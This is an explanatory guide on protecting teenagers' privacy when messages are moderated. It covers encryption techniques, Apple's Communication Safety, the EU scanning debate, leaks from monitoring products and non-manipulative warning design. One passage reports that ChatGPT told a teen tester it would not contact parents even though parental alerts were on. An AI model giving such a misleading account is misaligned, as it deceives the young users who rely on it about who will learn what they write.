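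Messages that a teenager has saved to show the school should be protected against the loss of the phone. *Threshold secret sharing* splits a key into several shares and requires a set number of them to rebuild it. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, where any ten can rebuild it but nine reveal nothing. The messaging tool could make three shares, one each for the teenager's phone, the company and an adult the teenager chose, and require any two to rebuild the key.

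The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the key is 7. The phone picks a random number, say 4, and calculates 7 + 4*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are 0, 4 and 8. Any two of them fix the line and therefore the key, but a single share fits all eleven possible keys equally well. (Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits.)

The company and the adult could still combine their shares without the teenager. The company should therefore notify the teenager and wait several days before it releases its share.

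### Ways to check a message the service can't read

The least intrusive way to check encrypted messages is to run the classifier on the teenager's phone and show the result only to the teenager. The phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so the classifier can read the same text and put a warning on the screen without sending anything off the device. Google's warning about nude images works this way. The company can't tell how often such warnings are wrong unless teenagers volunteer corrections, and a teenager can ignore every warning.

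The same classifier can also report to a guardian, the company or the police. The message is still encrypted in transit, but someone outside the conversation learns something about its contents. Even a label such as "possible self-harm" reveals a good deal. An operator that does this shouldn't tell teenagers that only they and their friends can know what they write. This design is technically close to the one that only warns, since an update could add reporting to the existing classifier.

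A third possibility is to let recipients report messages. The recipient already has the readable text and can show it to anyone, but the company needs to know that they didn't invent it. Facebook introduced a method called *message franking* for its encrypted chats in 2016:

1. The sender's phone computes a fingerprint of the message, using a random key, and sends the message and key to the recipient in encrypted form.
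2. The server sees only the fingerprint. It signs the fingerprint and passes everything on.
3. If the recipient reports the message, their phone reveals the text and the random key to the company.
4. The company recomputes the fingerprint and checks its own signature. If both match, the sender really did send that text.

Reporting works quite well in the 15-year-old's case if the insults arrive through the messaging tool, because the target of an insult usually recognises it. Some bullied teenagers, though, will fear retaliation if the bullies find out. Reporting works badly for grooming, because a teenager who trusts the sender has no reason to report anything.

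Secure hardware lets a server analyse messages without its operator being able to read them. The processor runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and issues a signed statement identifying the program. The phone checks the statement before it sends the message. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service on this principle in 2024, and WhatsApp announced a similar system in 2025 for summarising encrypted chats.

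In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the protection depends on the chip. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, university researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. They needed physical access to the server, which most thieves don't have but a dishonest data centre employee might. The operator also decides what the sealed program does with its results, so teenagers need someone independent to check both the code and the chip.

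The last way is to use *homomorphic encryption*, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. In one such scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. If E(2) is the encrypted count of insults in a message and each insult adds 3 points, the server can multiply E(2) × E(2) × E(2) to get the encrypted score, E(6), without being able to read the count or the score.

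Language models need far more complicated arithmetic, so they run slowly on encrypted messages. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2025) describes a protocol called NEXUS that ran a small model in 37.3 seconds with graphics processors, exchanging 164 megabytes of data. At that rate, checking five million messages a day would require about 2,200 such systems running around the clock, and a teenager sending 50 messages a day would use more than 8 gigabytes of data daily. Apple uses homomorphic encryption on iPhones, but for much simpler jobs such as looking up a caller's number.

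Even if the method needed less computation, someone would still have to decide who gets the results. The server produces an encrypted label that only the phone can open, so it can't alert anyone unless the phone passes the label on. A classifier running on the phone requires the same decision. The encrypted method's main benefit is that a weak phone could use a larger model.

The best combination for the messaging tool is a classifier on the phone that warns only the teenager, plus a report button. Secure hardware is a reasonable addition for difficult conversations if the teenager agrees and the result is sent only to their phone.

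### How Apple's Communication Safety changed

Communication Safety checks pictures and videos on a child's Apple device for nudity. Apple originally planned for it to notify parents but dropped that feature before release.

Under Apple's August 2021 plan, the phone would blur a sexually explicit photo in the Messages app and warn the child. It could also tell the child that viewing the photo would send their parents a message. Sending one would work the same way. According to TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024), parents of children under 13 could have chosen to receive these notifications. Apple would not have seen the photos.

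A coalition of advocacy groups objected in a letter to Apple, published by the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation. The groups argued that software for detecting explicit images often flags art and health information. They also said Apple had assumed that the "parent" account belonged to a parent and that the family got on well. They said an abusive adult might have set up the account, and that LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were particularly at risk.

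The EFF added that notifying parents would have broken end-to-end encryption. Apple could fairly answer that it still had no access to the messages, but users generally understand end-to-end encryption to mean that only the people in a conversation know what is in it. By that definition the EFF was right, because parents would have learned something about the conversation without the consent of the friend at the other end.

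There was still a good argument for the notification. Parents urgently need to know if an adult is sending sexual images to their ten-year-old, and a child who has come to trust that adult may well tap through the warning. Apple had limited the option to the youngest children and told them about it beforehand. Much of the criticism would have applied more strongly to the same feature for 15-year-olds.

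Communication Safety launched without the notification, in iOS 15.2. Apple has expanded it several times since:

- With iOS 17, it began to check videos and channels outside Messages, such as AirDrop.
- With iOS 18, children under 13 began to need a parent's passcode to view a flagged image, if the parent has set one.
- In June 2025, Apple (2025) announced that it would be on from the start for ages 13 to 17, including those with standard accounts.
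- With iOS 27, it added gore and violence, and an option to report nudity to Apple.

The passcode gives parents of young children a say in whether the child sees a blurred picture, without secretly reporting the child to them. A child who wants to see the picture has to ask, and if the child leaves it blurred, the parent is not told. A 15-year-old can view the picture after the warnings, or block the sender, leave the conversation or message a trusted adult. According to Apple, the analysis runs on the device, and the company receives neither the images nor any sign that the software flagged one.

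That changes if the child reports the sender. Apple then receives the image and may act against the sender's account or forward the report to the police. Reporting is useful against an adult stranger, but a 15-year-old who reports a picture from a classmate may not expect a police investigation. Apple should therefore mention the possibility on screen before the teenager confirms.

Communication Safety would not have detected the 15-year-old's bullying, because it checks images, not text. Apple's support page gives no figures for how often the feature misses nudity or flags something harmless.

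A 15-year-old can dismiss Apple's warning, but could not dismiss the block that the British government wants. Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit* reports that the government plans to make companies such as Apple and Google stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices. The companies had three months to act or face legislation.

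### The dispute over scanning on devices

On the same day in 2021, Apple announced a second system, meant to find known child sexual abuse material in photos that users uploaded to iCloud. Unlike the first, it could lead to a report to an outside organisation. The phone would reduce each photo to a *hash*, a number that stays the same if someone crops the photo slightly or removes the colour, and compare it with a list of hashes from child-protection organisations. Neither the user nor Apple would learn the result of any single comparison. Apple could open the matching results only after an account passed a set number of matches. It could then have staff check them and report the user to the US clearing house for such cases. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

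In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021), fourteen security researchers responded that scanning on devices is mass surveillance, even though it happens on millions of separate phones, because it examines people nobody suspects. It can also reach things people never intended to send.

The researchers were equally concerned that the scanner could be misused or attacked after launch. Nothing in the technology restricts it to child abuse material, so whoever controls the list can add political images to it. Users can't check for this because the list has to stay secret. The scanner also gives attackers a new target on every phone. Offenders can study it on their own devices to learn how to avoid detection, and others can craft harmless-looking images that trigger it.

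Support for the last concern came within weeks of Apple's announcement, when researchers extracted its hashing software from existing iPhones and produced different images with identical hashes. Apple's threshold and human review might have caught such fakes, but the one-in-a-trillion figure did not account for deliberate attacks. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Child-protection organisations reply that the critics overlook the privacy rights of children whose abuse circulates in these images. Neither a warning on the recipient's phone nor a reporting button can help these children when both sender and recipient want the material. In a statement carried by CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, the European Commission says that up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with reports from online services.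 The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, considers matching against known images effective and privacy-preserving.

Two senior British intelligence officials, Levy and Robinson, made the technical case for scanning on devices in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason why it could not be safe in many situations, provided that each kind of harm gets its own design. They thought critics had treated the flaws in one design as proof that no design could be safe.

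The 80% figure shows how much investigators rely on reports from services that can read their users' content. It doesn't show that scanning encrypted messages on phones would work as well, because offenders who know about the scanner may move elsewhere. But investigators lose important reports as more services adopt end-to-end encryption, and the critics' proposed substitutes, such as ordinary police work and reports from users, may not replace all of them.

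Little of the case for image matching in child protection applies to a tool that looks for bullying or self-harm, because there is no list of known bullying messages to match against. The tool has to judge each new message, and it makes far more mistakes than hash matching does. Any reports it sends to others therefore have to rest on what the family agreed to.

The critics' worry about later changes also applies to a tool that only warns. The developer can reduce it by denying the classifier network access, so that an update couldn't quietly add reporting. Publishing the code would let outsiders confirm the restriction.

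### Where the EU proposal stands

The EU has argued over scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original draft included scanning end-to-end encrypted content on users' devices. According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation. A note in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that by June 2026 neither side's negotiating mandate included orders to scan all of a service's users.

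The remaining dispute is mainly about scanning that companies choose to do. The ePrivacy Directive would normally forbid it, but a temporary exemption allowed it from 2021 until lapsing on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's executive director expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. On 23 July, the Council approved a replacement that runs until 3 April 2028 (CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026)).

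The European Parliament had added a limit to the exemption in its *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), excluding messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also exclude text that a phone scans just before encrypting it. According to the regulation's introductory text, encryption protects children too, and victims need confidentiality to speak safely with a trusted adult.

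The exemption has other conditions. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the message is about. This is hard to reconcile with using a language model that reads whole conversations. A person has to confirm suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies may keep the data for at most 12 months.

This exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so the messaging tool can't use it to look for bullying or signs of suicide, even in unencrypted messages. For those checks, the operator needs another way to comply with the ePrivacy Directive, such as the consent of the users concerned.

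Negotiators had not agreed on the permanent law by early December 2026. Parliament wants searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to look only for known material. At least nine member states want companies to be free to search for new images and grooming as well, according to a leaked German cable that the anoni.net community summarises in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). According to the same summary, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out.

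That agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a document leaked on 1 December in which Ireland, the Council's chair, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning messages on devices before they are encrypted. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), published on the website of a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

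On the other side, the Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, wants a permanent law that "leaves no blind spots for predators to exploit" (EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*). The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If those talks fail, the interim rules stay in force until 2028, so developers in the EU should design for them.

### Home proxies that decrypt web traffic

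Some parental tools, such as the home proxy that Charalambous and colleagues built for the Family Advice Suite, decrypt web traffic in transit to read it.

Normally a website proves its identity with a certificate, which the browser checks. A proxy between the browser and Facebook has to pose as each one to the other. For this to work, the family installs the proxy's master certificate on the child's computer, and the browser then accepts any site certificate that the proxy signs.

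If someone steals the proxy's signing key, they can impersonate any website to that child, including email and banking sites. This danger became public in 2015, when researchers found that interception software from the company Komodia used the same easily extracted key on every computer running a given product. Affected products included parental controls such as Keep My Family Secure.

The proxy also takes over checking certificates, and it may do this badly. For *Killed by Proxy* (2016), de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan examined 14 antivirus and parental control products for Windows. Four of them, as installed, would have let an attacker on the network impersonate any secure website.

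Proxies can also read less than they once could. They remove only the encryption between the browser and the website, so they can't read chats that have end-to-end encryption. Facebook began making that the default for personal chats in December 2023. A classifier on the phone avoids both problems. A family that still wants a proxy is better off with one that creates a unique key for each home, decrypts only a short list of sites, and doesn't store what it reads.

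### Leaks from monitoring products

Companies that monitor children hold exactly the data an abuser or blackmailer would want, and several have failed to protect it.

In 2018, ZDNet reported that TeenSafe had left two servers open to anyone on the internet. They held at least 10,200 records, including parents' email addresses and children's Apple account names and passwords in plain text. The app required families to turn off two-factor authentication, so a stranger could have used a password to get into a child's account. The same year, Motherboard reported that a hacker had accessed 281 gigabytes of monitored children's photos and videos held by another company, Family Orbit. In 2023, Cybernews found more than 300 million exposed records from KidSecurity, an app for tracking children.

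In 2021, McAfee's researchers reported that Netop Vision Pro, software teachers use to watch pupils' screens, sent its traffic unencrypted and had flaws that could let an attacker control pupils' computers.

Journalists and researchers report the failures they find, so these incidents don't show how common poor security is, but two studies looked more systematically. *Angel or Devil?* (Feal and colleagues, 2020) analysed 46 Android parental control apps and found that 11% sent personal data without encryption and 72% shared data with companies that their privacy policies did not mention. *Betrayed by the Guardian* (Ali and colleagues, 2020) tested network devices, Windows programs, browser extensions and Android apps. It found serious weaknesses in every group, including some that would let an attacker take over the tool. Both studies are six years old, and individual products may have improved.

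Encrypting data in transit would have fixed the apps that sent it unencrypted, but it would not have helped with the 72%, since a company can also encrypt the data it sends to an advertiser. Encryption in storage doesn't help much when a server gives readable records to anyone who requests them. A tool that never sends messages to a company avoids the central collection that most of these leaks came from.

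Alerts can leak even if the stored messages are secure. In March 2025, the Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that a school district in Vancouver, Washington, had accidentally given them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents in response to a public records request about Gaggle, its monitoring software. The documents included writing about depression, suicide and sexuality. Anyone with the link could open Gaggle's screenshots of them without a password.

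Gaggle has since made the links require a login after 72 hours. It keeps them open until then so that a school's emergency contact, woken at night, can read the alert on a phone without hunting for a password. A delay could be dangerous, but the alert could show the student's name and the type of concern immediately and require a login only to read what the student wrote.

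## Informing and warning the teenager without pressure

Before a moderation tool checks anything, its operator should explain to teenagers what it checks, what it stores, who may learn about a flagged message and when, and how they can object. Teenagers who don't know that the tool checks their messages can't take that into account when they write, and those who don't know about alerts may first hear of them from an angry parent.

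### What to explain before the tool starts

Learning how an existing product protects teenagers' data can take a lot of reading. When Common Sense Media assessed ChatGPT for Teens, reviewers went through more than 31 official OpenAI policies, as well as blog posts and marketing materials. On more than a third of their criteria, they still found no clear disclosure or no commitment in the legal documents. They also looked for a warning that, according to a BBC article, should appear before a user shares personal information, but they found no official documentation of it and couldn't make it appear.

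A 15-year-old needs a shorter explanation than the long privacy policies that are useful to regulators and lawyers. Under the UK's Children's Code, a company should provide full privacy information, plus a "bite-sized" explanation whenever it starts a new use of a child's data, according to *4. Transparency* from the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 should be able to choose between text and video or audio, and to switch to a simpler or more detailed version. The information must also be accurate, so a company shouldn't promise protection that it doesn't routinely provide.

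A chatbot's replies can contradict an accurate notice that parents may be alerted. One of Common Sense Media's testers used a 16-year-old's account that was linked to a parent's and had notifications on, and ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact parents. This is technically true because OpenAI sends the notifications, but a teenager who relied on it could be unpleasantly surprised when their parents were alerted.

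The messaging tool with 100,000 teenage users could show the following notice to a 15-year-old who has chosen an adult called Sam to receive alerts:

> This app checks your messages, including those your friends send you, for bullying and threats. If it finds a serious threat, it alerts Sam, the adult you chose. Sam gets the date and the type of threat, but never your words, and you see each alert too. The checks run on your phone, and our staff can't read your chats. Your phone keeps labels like "possible bullying" for 30 days and a record of any alert for 90 days, but the app makes no copies of your messages. The app makes mistakes, and you can mark a label as wrong in Settings. You can also turn off the checks there. If you do, Sam will hear that alerts have stopped, but not why. If you want to talk to someone now, you can tap here for a helpline, and we won't record that you did.

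The alert comes first because many teenagers won't read to the end of the notice. In *Testing user controls with children* (2025), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had 2,403 teenagers aged 13 to 17 sign up to a mock video platform. They typically spent six or seven seconds on the screen where they chose a content setting, and only 13 followed the link explaining what "harmful content" meant. At 200 words a minute, a teenager can read about 23 words in seven seconds. The notice has about 140 words, but its first two sentences have 22. The operator can repeat the rest when it becomes relevant, for example by explaining how to contest a label when the first label appears.

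The Children's Code requires a sign that shows the child when a parent is monitoring them, and the ICO's *11. Parental controls* suggests an icon that lights up. It also asks companies to inform parents about the child's right to privacy, because persistent monitoring may weaken a child's sense of private space and affect how their identity develops, particularly as they mature. Teenagers soon stop noticing an icon that is always lit, so tapping it should open the notice and show the name of whoever receives alerts.

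### Where persuasion becomes undue influence

Once the tool finds something, the operator has to decide how much pressure to put on the teenager. The table lists four ways of responding to the bullied 15-year-old.

| | What the tool does | What the teenager might see |
|---|---|---|
| Information | States facts and leaves the decision open | "This chat has insults in it. Your school has a counsellor." |
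| Persuasion | Openly recommends something and gives true reasons | "We think it's worth telling someone, because bullying can go on for weeks." |
| Undue influence | Gets a result through pressure, deception or the teenager's immaturity | "If you keep this secret, you're letting the bullies win." |
| Blocking | Openly removes a choice | "You can't open messages from this sender." |

Blocking interferes more than the other three, but the teenager knows about it and can argue against it. Undue influence leaves every option on the screen but makes some of them very hard to choose. True information can have the same effect if a designer picks only the most frightening facts. Designers can check a warning by asking whether it would still work if the developer explained to the teenager why each word, colour and button was there. A sincere recommendation would still work after that explanation,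 but a button reading "No, I don't care about my safety" would not.

The ICO's *13. Nudge techniques* gives examples of manipulative design. A large green "yes" may sit above a "no" in small print, or a company may describe its preferred option in warmer language. A low-privacy setting may take one click when the private one takes six. The Children's Code forbids using such techniques to get unnecessary data from children or make them turn off privacy protections, but it allows companies to steer children towards breaks and sources of support. For teenagers, it favours explanations and choices that make them think.

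Showing a parent a private conversation could count as either seeking support or giving up privacy. For older children, the ICO suggests presenting a parent's help as one option alongside other resources. This suits a 15-year-old, who may prefer to talk to a counsellor or an aunt, and it is essential for anyone whose parent is dangerous.

The tool can be firm about a real danger without deceiving anyone, by blocking something openly and explaining why. The best argument for going further and pressuring the teenager is that groomers use pressure constantly. They flatter a 14-year-old, hurry them and give them secrets to keep, and a neutral warning may not be enough to counter that. But the classifier will often be wrong, and a frightening message about an innocent friend does harm. A teenager who sees through one exaggerated warning also has less reason to believe the next.

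Developers can check their draft messages against the six common means of persuasion that Alshakhsi, Al‐Thani and colleagues (2025) taught to children aged 11 to 15 in *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*: returning favours, liking, following the crowd, scarcity, authority, and staying consistent with earlier commitments. If a draft says "You promised to stay safe", which relies on the last of these, the developer can ask whether it gives the teenager any actual reason.

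### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion is material and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting age covers systems that distort behaviour "with the objective, or the effect", in the wording quoted by Wiggin, a UK law firm, so it can apply even when the distortion is unintended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on manipulation also applies when nobody intended to manipulate.

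The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these rules. They distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which is likely when a system operates transparently, makes free and informed consent easier and complies with other relevant laws, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Their examples of exploitation include an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges. The vulnerabilities covered include cognitive and emotional ones, but the ban does not apply to toys, games and learning apps that generally benefit children, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

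Most bad warnings will not cause the significant harm that Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires for a ban. A guilt-tripping button that makes a teenager read a page about bullying is probably lawful under that article. A warning that frightened a 15-year-old into showing everything to a violent parent could breach it, especially if the operator knew that this happened in some families. Even without significant harm, the GDPR's requirement to treat people fairly still applies, and the ICO bases its objections to manipulative design on that requirement.

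### What trials of warnings have found

Researchers have designed many more warnings for teenagers than they have tested realistically, as *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) points out. Realistic testing is difficult because researchers cannot ethically expose a teenager to a real predator to see whether a warning helps.

In *Strike at the Root*, Agha, Badillo-Urquiola and Wisniewski (2023) had teenagers design warnings based on risks they had faced. For a bullying comment, their design hid the text and let the user view, delete or report it. For a stranger's inappropriate message, the user could continue, leave or block the sender. Researchers then asked 14 teenagers aged 13 to 18 to make invented characters and dangerous situations more believable, so that a simulated social network could stand in for a real one.

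Agha (2024), in *Co-Designing and Evaluating Adolescent Online Safety Nudges with Teens*, used a simulation in which a person behind the scenes did what the software would do. The teenagers found warnings most useful in high-risk situations, such as exposure to explicit content, and valued what they could learn from them. This is the most realistic evidence available on warnings about specific online dangers. It supports saving warnings for serious cases, but doesn't establish that they reduce harm outside a simulation. An earlier survey by Masaki, Shibata and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Nudge Designs to Help Adolescent SNS Users*, found that nudges could reduce risky choices, but the students were responding to nine written scenarios.

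The larger trials concern settings. In the 2025 trial, Ofcom asked teenagers whether the mock platform should recommend harmful content to them. With neither answer preselected, 51% chose not to receive it. Preselecting that answer and reversing the order of the options raised the share to 69%, though reversing the order alone made no significant difference. The share was 63% in another group, which saw the same preselected answer with a message explaining that the content would remain on the platform but wouldn't appear directly in their feed. Most of the difference came from boys, 55% of whom chose not to receive the content with the message, compared with 68% without it. Among girls, the shares were 72% and 70%.

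Ofcom says the message backfired slightly, as fewer teenagers kept the protective setting. The overall drop was only weakly significant, and the comparison of boys and girls was exploratory, so these results may not recur. The message also failed only if its aim was to get as many teenagers as possible to keep the setting. It was accurate, and a teenager who understands a setting and then rejects it has made an informed choice.

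A bigger trial followed between December 2025 and January 2026. For Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), 5,717 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 3,201 adults scrolled through a mock social media feed. After six posts, a pop-up invited them to review nine privacy settings, all switched on. One group saw no further message. Another saw a short explanation under each type of setting, such as a note that other people might see their location. The remaining groups got a similar explanation and had to confirm their choice, either when they saved a change or when they left the settings page.

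The messages made no detectable difference. Ofcom's technical report, *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026), found that 6.0% of teenagers turned off at least one setting when there was no message, and 5.6% to 6.2% did when there was one. There was little room for improvement, since about 94% kept every setting on anyway. Nearly a quarter of the teenagers never opened the settings, and the confirmation messages appeared only to the few who tried to turn something off. The trial is therefore weak evidence about warnings that interrupt someone in danger.

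The study is better evidence of how defaults work. Half of the 16- and 17-year-olds who kept both messaging protections on said that in real life they wanted people they weren't connected with to be able to message them. They may not have cared about settings in a mock app. But an operator can't treat an untouched default as agreement, and this matters most when the default sends information about the teenager to someone else.

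Warnings tend to do better in opinion surveys than in measurements of behaviour. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 rated 13 health warnings about social media, a suggestion to take a break and an unrelated message about seatbelts. They rated all the health warnings and the break suggestion as more discouraging than the seatbelt message, by 0.32 to 0.62 points on average, according to HealthDay's *Social Media Warnings Could Discourage Use Among Teens, Young Adults* (2026). Warnings about depression, anxiety and general mental health did best, while one about addiction did no better than the break suggestion. Teenagers and young adults responded similarly. The researchers measured what participants expected to do and plan to test actual use next.

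The effect can disappear when researchers measure behaviour. In a preregistered experiment (Celadin, 2024), 4,081 participants entered a simulated news feed, some after seeing one of seven messages that appealed to things like empathy, reputation or social norms. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. These were general appeals shown before people entered the feed, so a specific warning at the right moment might still work better.

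### Choosing the timing, wording and options

A warning should arrive early enough for the teenager to act on it. In an earlier Ofcom trial with 2,800 adults, a mock video platform either skipped videos flagged as harmful or played them automatically. Similar numbers of people ended up skipping the videos in both versions, but when the videos played automatically, many people had already watched part of them. The tool should therefore blur an upsetting image before explaining why.

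A single insult may mean nothing, so a tool that warns teenagers about bullying can wait for several flags from the same sender. Suppose a friend sends 25 harmless messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag over 30 days is about 53%, but the chance of three or more is only about 4%. Waiting for three flags would therefore prevent false warnings about most friends. If the classifier detects 80% of insults, the tool would still usually give a warning after about four real ones. It would still misjudge friends who insult each other for fun. An explicit threat should trigger a warning at once.

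The operator also has to keep other pop-ups out of sensitive conversations. In one of Common Sense Media's test conversations, about hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT prompted the tester to choose between two replies. In another, about disordered eating, it prompted the tester for an App Store rating.

In the earlier example of five million messages a day, only about 7% of flagged messages were real bullying. A warning that said "This person is bullying you" after every flag would be wrong about 93% of the time. Developers will still be tempted to use confident wording because it is more persuasive. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* compared the statements that alcohol "causes" and "may cause" cancer among 799 American adults. The stronger wording made people more convinced of the link and made drinking seem riskier, but it also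 provoked *reactance*, the urge to resist a message that seems to limit one's freedom. Reactance offset about a fifth of the increase in belief and about a third of the increase in perceived risk.

Teenagers may resist warnings more strongly than adults do. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, participants aged 18 to 25 showed more reactance to tobacco messages than those aged 26 to 35, but the study included nobody under 18. A classifier's warning about a friendship is also far less certain than a warning that alcohol causes cancer, so the tool should state this uncertainty even if that makes the warning less persuasive.

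A warning without pressure has less force, but giving a specific reason makes up for some of that. If the warning reads "Three messages from this person contain insults" instead of "Our AI has detected a risk", the teenager can check the messages and disagree.

**Words a 13-year-old can read.** Common Sense Media ran identical mental health prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT. The replies became about half as long but harder to read, rising from grade 8.1 to 9.7 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the US school grade a text requires:

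Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Between the two rounds of tests, the share of replies at ninth-grade level or above rose from 35% to 64%. Americans usually enter ninth grade at 14, so many replies were too hard for the youngest users. One reply used the word "phantosmia", which means smelling something that isn't there. The underlying model may have changed between rounds, so the teenage settings didn't necessarily cause the increase. The readability formula also measures only the length of words and sentences, so it rates "Your heart may stop" as very easy to read, even though the sentence could terrify a teenager alone at night. Operators should use the formula to find hard sentences and then ask teenagers what they understood.

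Even a short message should include a question. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource included one, such as whether the user felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. Asking "Are you safe right now?" respects the teenager's knowledge of their own situation and may reveal something the classifier missed.

Refusing should take as much effort as accepting. The buttons should be the same size, and the teenager should be able to choose "Not now" without giving a reason. The options should include doing nothing, getting help without involving a parent, and marking the warning as wrong. A long menu would be hard for a distressed teenager to use, so the tool can put reporting and blocking on the next screen.

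Clinicians advising Common Sense Media judged that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. One unnecessary referral does little damage, and a company may reasonably prefer it to a missed crisis. But a teenager who sees referrals after every question about concentrating in class may stop reading them. ChatGPT also wasn't consistently cautious, since the share of its replies to depression prompts that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% after it.

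The messaging tool could show at most one bullying warning per conversation each week, unless the messages become more serious. Dismissing a warning about insults shouldn't turn off warnings about threats.

### One warning rewritten

Suppose the 15-year-old is telling a friend about the bullies, and the tool shows this:

> **DANGER!** This person is bullying you. Continuing this conversation will cause serious psychological harm. Responsible teenagers notify their parents immediately.
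>
> Large green button: **Protect me and share everything with my parents**
>
> Small grey link: No, I don't care about my safety

The warning accuses the one person who is helping. It states a guess as fact, predicts harm without evidence and implies that a teenager who wants privacy is irresponsible. A teenager who accepts it shares the whole conversation, including the friend's words. The three sentences after "DANGER!" contain 19 words and 46 syllables, so their reading level is about grade 15, or university level.

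A better version would be:

> This chat has some insults in it. Is someone giving you a hard time? The app may have got this wrong. The app hasn't told anyone.
>
> Three buttons of equal size: **See who can help**, **Not now**, **This is wrong**

This scores at about grade 1.5, though the formula isn't reliable for such short texts. The question works whether the friend is the bully, the bullies are somewhere else or the two are joking. "See who can help" would open a list with a helpline, the school counsellor and any adult the teenager has chosen. Sharing messages would be a separate decision with its own preview. The plain style may seem childish to teenagers. One participant in Ofcom's 2025 trial wrote of the protective setting that "It’s for babies if you turn it on". Teenagers should therefore try the wording before release, and the tool shouldn't imitate their slang.

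### When to do more than warn

A warning leaves the decision to the teenager, which is sometimes not enough protection. Firmer intervention is easiest to justify when the harm would be serious and hard to undo, there is little time, and the classifier is reliable for that kind of danger. Manipulation by someone else strengthens the justification because the teenager may dismiss any warning.

If a 14-year-old is about to send their home address to a new contact whose messages look like grooming, the tool could hold the message for ten minutes, explain why and offer a helpline. This delay would be hard to defend for a rude joke, but it is easier to justify here because the teenager can't take back an address once it is sent, and a false positive would only delay the message briefly.

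In its table on nudging, the ICO tells companies to consider further interventions for those aged 13 to 15, depending on the risks, but does not include this advice for those aged 16 and 17. A 17-year-old's judgement deserves more weight than a younger teenager's, although a credible threat to someone's life could justify stepping in at any age.

Reasonable people disagree about homework, a low-stakes case. During study hours set by a parent, ChatGPT can offer a teenager a "Show me the answer" button. OpenAI says this gives teenagers agency over how they learn, but Common Sense Media wants the button removed. A 17-year-old should probably have that choice, but OpenAI shouldn't let parents believe that the study setting blocks answers. Reminders can also replace firmer limits. With Study mode off, ChatGPT reminded testers about it in 91% of runs but completed all 80 assignments, up from about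 80% of them before the launch.

When a tool blocks something, it should show the teenager what it blocked, how long the block will last and how to appeal. It should also keep helplines and health information accessible, because a block triggered by the word "suicide" could cut off the teenagers who most need them.

### How a teenager can contest a label

A 15-year-old who repeated insults might find their own message labelled "possible bully". If a fully automated decision based on that label significantly affected them, UK law would let them challenge it and ask for human review, as the ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions* explains.

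Most labels that only the teenager sees won't count as significant decisions, but the operator should still offer the rights that apply to such decisions. In its updated guidance of May 2026, the ICO tells organisations to avoid profiling children or making automated decisions about them "wherever possible", according to A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* (2026). The ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children’s code* also calls for prominent tools that let children correct or erase their data and object to its use.

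For the messaging tool, contesting a label could work like this:

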